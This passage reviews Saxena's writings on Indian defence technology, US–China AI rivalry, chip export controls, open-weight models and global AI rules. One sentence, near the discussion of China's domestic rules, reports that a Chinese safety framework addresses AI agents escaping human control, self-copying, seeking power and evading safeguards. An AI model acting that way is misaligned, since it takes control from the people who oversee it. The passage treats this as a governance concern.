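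*Tech By Theater* (2025), a short Takshashila Institution blog post that the institution's staff page lists among Saxena's, makes the most detailed proposal and the only one that gives AI a role in India's forces. It suggests replacing unified bodies such as the national cyber and space agencies with a "tech fusion pod" in each of India's future regional commands. Each pod would combine research with operational planning and defend its region's networks and critical infrastructure. It could bring in ethical hackers, consultants, commercial operators of drone swarms, and AI-enabled "staff" for practising dogfights and simulating decisions. The Chief of Defence Staff would be the main cyber commander. The post also calls for regional training centres, since India has only one signals intelligence school, and for security clearance reform so that outsiders could take part.

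Using AI for training is a sensible place to start, because a mistake in a simulated dogfight does little harm. Breaking up the national agencies is harder to justify. An attack on a power grid or a satellite could affect more than one command's territory, and India would have to spread its scarce specialists across several pods. China has kept its cyber and information forces under central control after trouble with departments that did not share information. Under the post's proposal, the headquarters of the integrated defence staff would handle coordination, but the post does not explain how it would stop each pod from building systems that the others could not use.

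## AI regulation, international rules and US–China competition

Saxena wrote most directly about AI in *The Quest for Supremacy and Sagacity in AI* (2023), her four-page review of Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds*. In the book, Scharre describes a contest between the United States and China over data, computing power, talent and institutions. Much of the review summarises the book, so separating her views from Scharre's takes some care.

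Scharre thinks the United States has an advantage in talent because foreign researchers come there to study and then stay. He wants governments to invest in algorithms and computing power because he expects the costs to outgrow private budgets. That had not happened by 2026, when private companies such as Anthropic were still building the leading models. Scharre also describes Chinese surveillance, including the 500 million facial recognition cameras and the police platform that monitors people in Xinjiang. In 2019 Liz O'Sullivan, an employee of the American firm Clarifai, protested to her boss about the company's AI work for the US Defense Department, and a wider revolt in the industry followed. Scharre notes that Chinese technology workers who openly criticised their government would risk jail.

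Saxena gives her own points much less space. She concludes from Scharre's examples of deepfakes that countries must invest in both more capable AI and protection against its misuse. She argues that AI needs global rules, which would take a multilateral effort. She doubts that India and China can build confidence over military AI, given China's recent behavior. She also thinks the AI world is splitting into "two large bins", one led by China and attractive to authoritarian governments, and the other led by the United States and its democratic allies.

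Saxena's advice on investment is hard to dispute, but it is difficult to apply because she does not suggest who should pay or how to divide the money. Her other points are in tension, since global rules need both groups to agree, and that becomes harder as the groups move further apart.

### Testing the two-group claim

Saxena cited governments' actions as evidence of the split. India and the United States had just launched an initiative on critical and emerging technologies, partly because of their shared rivalry with China. Japan and the Netherlands had backed American controls on selling chipmaking tools to China. Several governments, including those of Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Zimbabwe, were willing to import Chinese surveillance methods.

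According to *India and the United States*, published by ISAS, a South Asia research institute in Singapore, the two countries have moved closer through Pax Silica, a framework for semiconductor supply chains, and a separate AI partnership. They did so despite a bitter dispute over tariffs in 2025.

Despite the competition between the two governments, many American firms now use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) covered a congressional report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among them. The firms choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The report's Republican sponsors called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They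 wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The PLA has asked suppliers for tools based on DeepSeek's models, so Chinese military units and American companies are using the same kind of technology.

The quality gap is also small. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks.

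The July 2026 opinion article *Let’s make China work for us, securely* suggests that India's choice of AI supplier need not match its choice of ally. If an Indian bank builds a service on Claude or ChatGPT, every query goes to a company under American jurisdiction, which could lose permission to serve India. If the bank runs a Chinese open-weight model on Indian hardware, the queries stay in India and nobody abroad can switch the model off. The cheaper Chinese option might therefore leave India more independent. The argument is convincing on access but less so on trust, because a bank can hold a copy of a model without knowing what its developers trained into it.

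Chinese developers also depend on American work. The Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (2026) concerns distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The practice angers Americans, but it may also hold China back, because developers that rely on copying have less reason to find their own methods.

Saxena's claim therefore describes government alliances fairly well and the market for AI models badly. The alliances are also less solid than the review suggested, as she later recognised. In August 2025 she wrote *Why Is Trump Attacking India But Growing Soft Towards China* for NDTV, after the United States had put a 50 per cent tariff on Indian goods while negotiating with China. She suggested that the Trump administration believed it could handle China alone and so saw less need for India, and that India and the United States' common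 front against China may always have been more "hope" than "reality".

The column is about tariffs, Russian oil and rare earths, and does not discuss AI or chips, but it shows how quickly India's position can change. Saxena had argued in an earlier Deccan Herald column, *Why a China-US thaw may not be in India’s economic interests*, that India could use its relationship with the United States to seek concessions. By August 2025, the United States was demanding concessions from India. She advised India to keep negotiating, diversify its supply chains and reform its own economy.

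### Chip controls and technological separation

Saxena examined the economics of the US–China rivalry in a paper on how governments treat critical technologies. It appeared in *Assessing the Global and Local Landscape of 'Critical Technologies'* (2024), a collection of conference papers by Naik, Kumar and colleagues. The four contributors, Saxena among them, each wrote a separate paper.

Saxena explains decoupling as trying to stop relying on a rival by making a technology at home or buying it from friendly countries. Chips are hard to decouple because the United States is strong in design while East Asia does most of the fabrication and packaging. Drawing on an International Monetary Fund working paper, she describes what happens when governments cut the trade. At first, American chip firms lose a market and their workers lose income, while Chinese buyers pay more for substitutes. Over time,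 each side puts money and people into work that the other does more efficiently. Both also learn less from foreign technology, which slows innovation. She notes that the governments had made little effort to assess these costs.

Saxena finds that the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and China's revised law on scientific and technological progress both support domestic research, companies and skilled workers. But Chinese writers describe the stakes more dramatically, comparing mastery of a core technology to obtaining a national treasure and failure to master it to endangering the nation's lifeline. *PLA Daily*'s list of nine core technologies that had gained importance in 2023 included generative AI, military robotics, ship-launched drones and defences against drones.

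In the same paper, Saxena describes the American export controls of October 2022 and October 2023, which restricted the sale of AI chips that could help modernise the Chinese military. The policy has since changed direction more than once. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale there. Meanwhile, Congress was becoming more interested in restricting what Chinese companies could do with chips outside China, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains.

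The United States has now acted on that concern. Chinese developers could previously use advanced American chips without bringing them into China by renting computing power from data centres abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, November 2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources at or near Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models. They expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this overseas access completely.

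Experts disagree about whether the controls are worth keeping. McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks they should remain because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. Saxena's colleague Kotasthane (2026), writing from India's position in *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, argues that the controls bring diminishing returns. Both can be partly right. Chinese models came close to the frontier despite the controls, but their developers could still rent American chips at the time. The new rule will test how much that access mattered.

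In her 2024 paper, Saxena explains what the controls are for and what decoupling costs, but she doesn't argue that India should support or oppose the controls. Other papers in the collection advise India directly. Naik, for example, recommends stricter criteria for calling a technology critical.

The Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*, a June 2026 post that appears on Saxena's staff page, covers a different American tool, a list of companies that the US Department of War considers linked to the Chinese military. The 2026 edition added a net 54 companies to the previous year's 134. The newcomers included Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop AI models, and the robot maker Unitree. A listing is not a sanction, but from 30 June 2026 the department may not sign new contracts with listed companies or their subsidiaries. A wider ban on buying their goods and services begins a year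 later.

The post's author expects the list to widen the divide between American and Chinese technology, because universities and businesses also treat it as a warning. That is plausible for robots and anything sold to the American military, but less convincing for open-weight models, which a company with no defence contracts can download without buying anything from the developer. Many American companies were doing this five months after the update.

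Data is another of Scharre's battlegrounds, and Saxena discussed it in a 2023 note on TikTok for Pranay Kotasthane's *Technopolitik*, a Takshashila newsletter and podcast on technology and international relations. Under "Project Texas", TikTok was moving its American users' data to servers run by the US company Oracle. Forbes then found that TikTok had stored creators' financial details, including social security and tax numbers, on servers in China. When two senators asked for an explanation, TikTok's chief executive replied that its definition of protected data had "certain, limited exceptions". The note is about storage and access, and is relevant to AI only because such data can also train models. It is closer to Saxena's work on China's data-export rules, where the argument also depended on what a definition left out.

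### China's domestic rules

China began regulating recommendation algorithms in March 2022, "deep synthesis" (media that AI has made or altered) in January 2023, and public generative AI services in August 2023. The rules require providers to control harmful content, label some synthetic media and register certain algorithms with the authorities.

Saxena appears to have written no dedicated work on AI regulation or international AI rules. None of the titles on her Takshashila Institution staff page, or in its list of her newspaper columns, plainly concerns either subject. The closest is a post called "More Letters, Low Bars, and Lesser Opportunities", tagged regulation, China and high-tech geopolitics. In the critical technologies paper, she mentions that China's 2017 AI plan aimed to have AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessments in place by 2025. Her colleagues wrote *State of AI Governance,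 2024*, which is part of Takshashila's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme*.

China's concerns have since grown beyond content and labels. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* (2026) covers a Chinese safety framework that deals with AI agents acting outside human control, copying themselves, seeking power and getting around safeguards. Western governments and laboratories share these worries, so common rules might suit both sides on at least this subject.

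### Confidence-building and common rules

Confidence-building measures are agreed steps, such as notifications and hotlines, that lower the risk of accidental conflict between rivals. According to Saxena, Scharre advises that India and China must carry out their existing measures and agree on more before they can cooperate on military AI. Saxena replied that this would be hard to do because China had shown little willingness to take India's interests into account. She was writing three years after the deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers in the Galwan Valley.

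Saxena does not propose a specific measure, but the Indian and Chinese armies could, for example, notify each other before testing autonomous drones near the Line of Actual Control and keep a hotline open in case a drone crossed it by mistake. This would help with accidents even if neither side trusted the other. A promise to limit autonomy would be much harder to enforce, because a drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one with a remote pilot.

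India and China have since shown that they can agree on simpler matters. In a column for The Times of India, summarised by the Takshashila Institution, Saxena wrote that their 2024 agreement on patrols in eastern Ladakh was holding and that both armies were checking it with verification patrols. She still saw a deeper rift between the two countries. An agreement on military AI would be harder to verify, because soldiers can see whether the other side has kept to an agreed route but have no comparable way to inspect the software in its drones.

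Saxena was also sceptical about quick progress at the United Nations. In another 2023 note for *Technopolitik*, she followed talks on the security of information technology, where El Salvador and Czechia had called for standards of responsible state behaviour in AI and quantum technology. She thought the effort would be "futile" until states agreed on what counted as harmful use, since both technologies have peaceful and military uses. That is a demanding precondition. States could first agree on narrower rules, such as not attacking hospitals' computers, with or without AI, and leave the general definition for later.

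Two of Saxena's newsletter pieces report how Chinese writers approach such rules. *Ruminations & Ragers*, from September 2025, summarises what Chinese scholars said around the Xiangshan Forum, an annual security conference in Beijing. The piece is probably the newsletter version of "The Worldview from Xiangshan", a post listed on her staff page. One of the scholars, Chen Zhimin of Fudan University, complained that a few rich countries and companies monopolised the core technologies and that efforts to govern AI were scattered. He presented China as a leader in sharing AI with developing countries.

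Military AI comes up only briefly. Song Haitao, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, called for international cooperation in governing it, but also praised AI's ability to give commanders a precise picture of every domain. Saxena reports this without comment, though it deserves some, because Song was promoting the military advantages of a technology he wanted to regulate. He did not explain which uses the rules should forbid.

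Saxena is more critical in *It's The Rules, Stupid*, from July 2026, which examines a *PLA Daily* article on "rules warfare". The article, published under a pen name that Saxena thinks probably stands for a group, argues that a country can defeat a rival without fighting by controlling the rules the rival must live under. If the country's technical standards become global, the rival's products lose their markets. If other countries accept its reading of international law, the rival's actions become violations. If it leads an international institution, it can set the conditions for joining. The rival must then either break the rules and suffer for it or follow them from a weaker position.

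A railway dispute in the same issue of the newsletter shows how the first of these can work, though Saxena does not make the connection. A contract for India's high-speed line between Mumbai and Ahmedabad went to a European signalling system. A Japanese business magazine argued that this would shut out Japan's trains, which use a different system, and keep Japanese technology out of India's future network.

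Saxena finds three faults in the theory. If every standards body is a battlefield, the word "war" no longer distinguishes anything. China also cannot easily champion an international order centred on the United Nations while treating UN agencies as weapons. Publishing the idea in the military's newspaper gives China's rivals a reason to tell other countries not to trust China's proposals. She allows that the article was mainly for Chinese readers and may not be doctrine, since it appeared in a section for ideas still under debate.

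Even so, she finds it plausible that Beijing already shares the article's aims, because China has been passing laws to counter foreign sanctions and the reach of foreign courts. Those laws are weak evidence for such a large claim, since a government that only wanted to protect its companies from American blacklists and export controls would pass much the same ones.

The piece mentions AI only in a list of Chinese proposals for new rules. These include the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and calls for a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Saxena does not examine what such an agreement would cover, though its effect would depend on how it defined these weapons. A ban limited to weapons that nobody could switch off would leave most armed drones legal, while a ban on every weapon that can choose its own target could include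 some air defence systems that armies already use. A country that got its preferred definition adopted could restrict its rivals' weapons while keeping its own.
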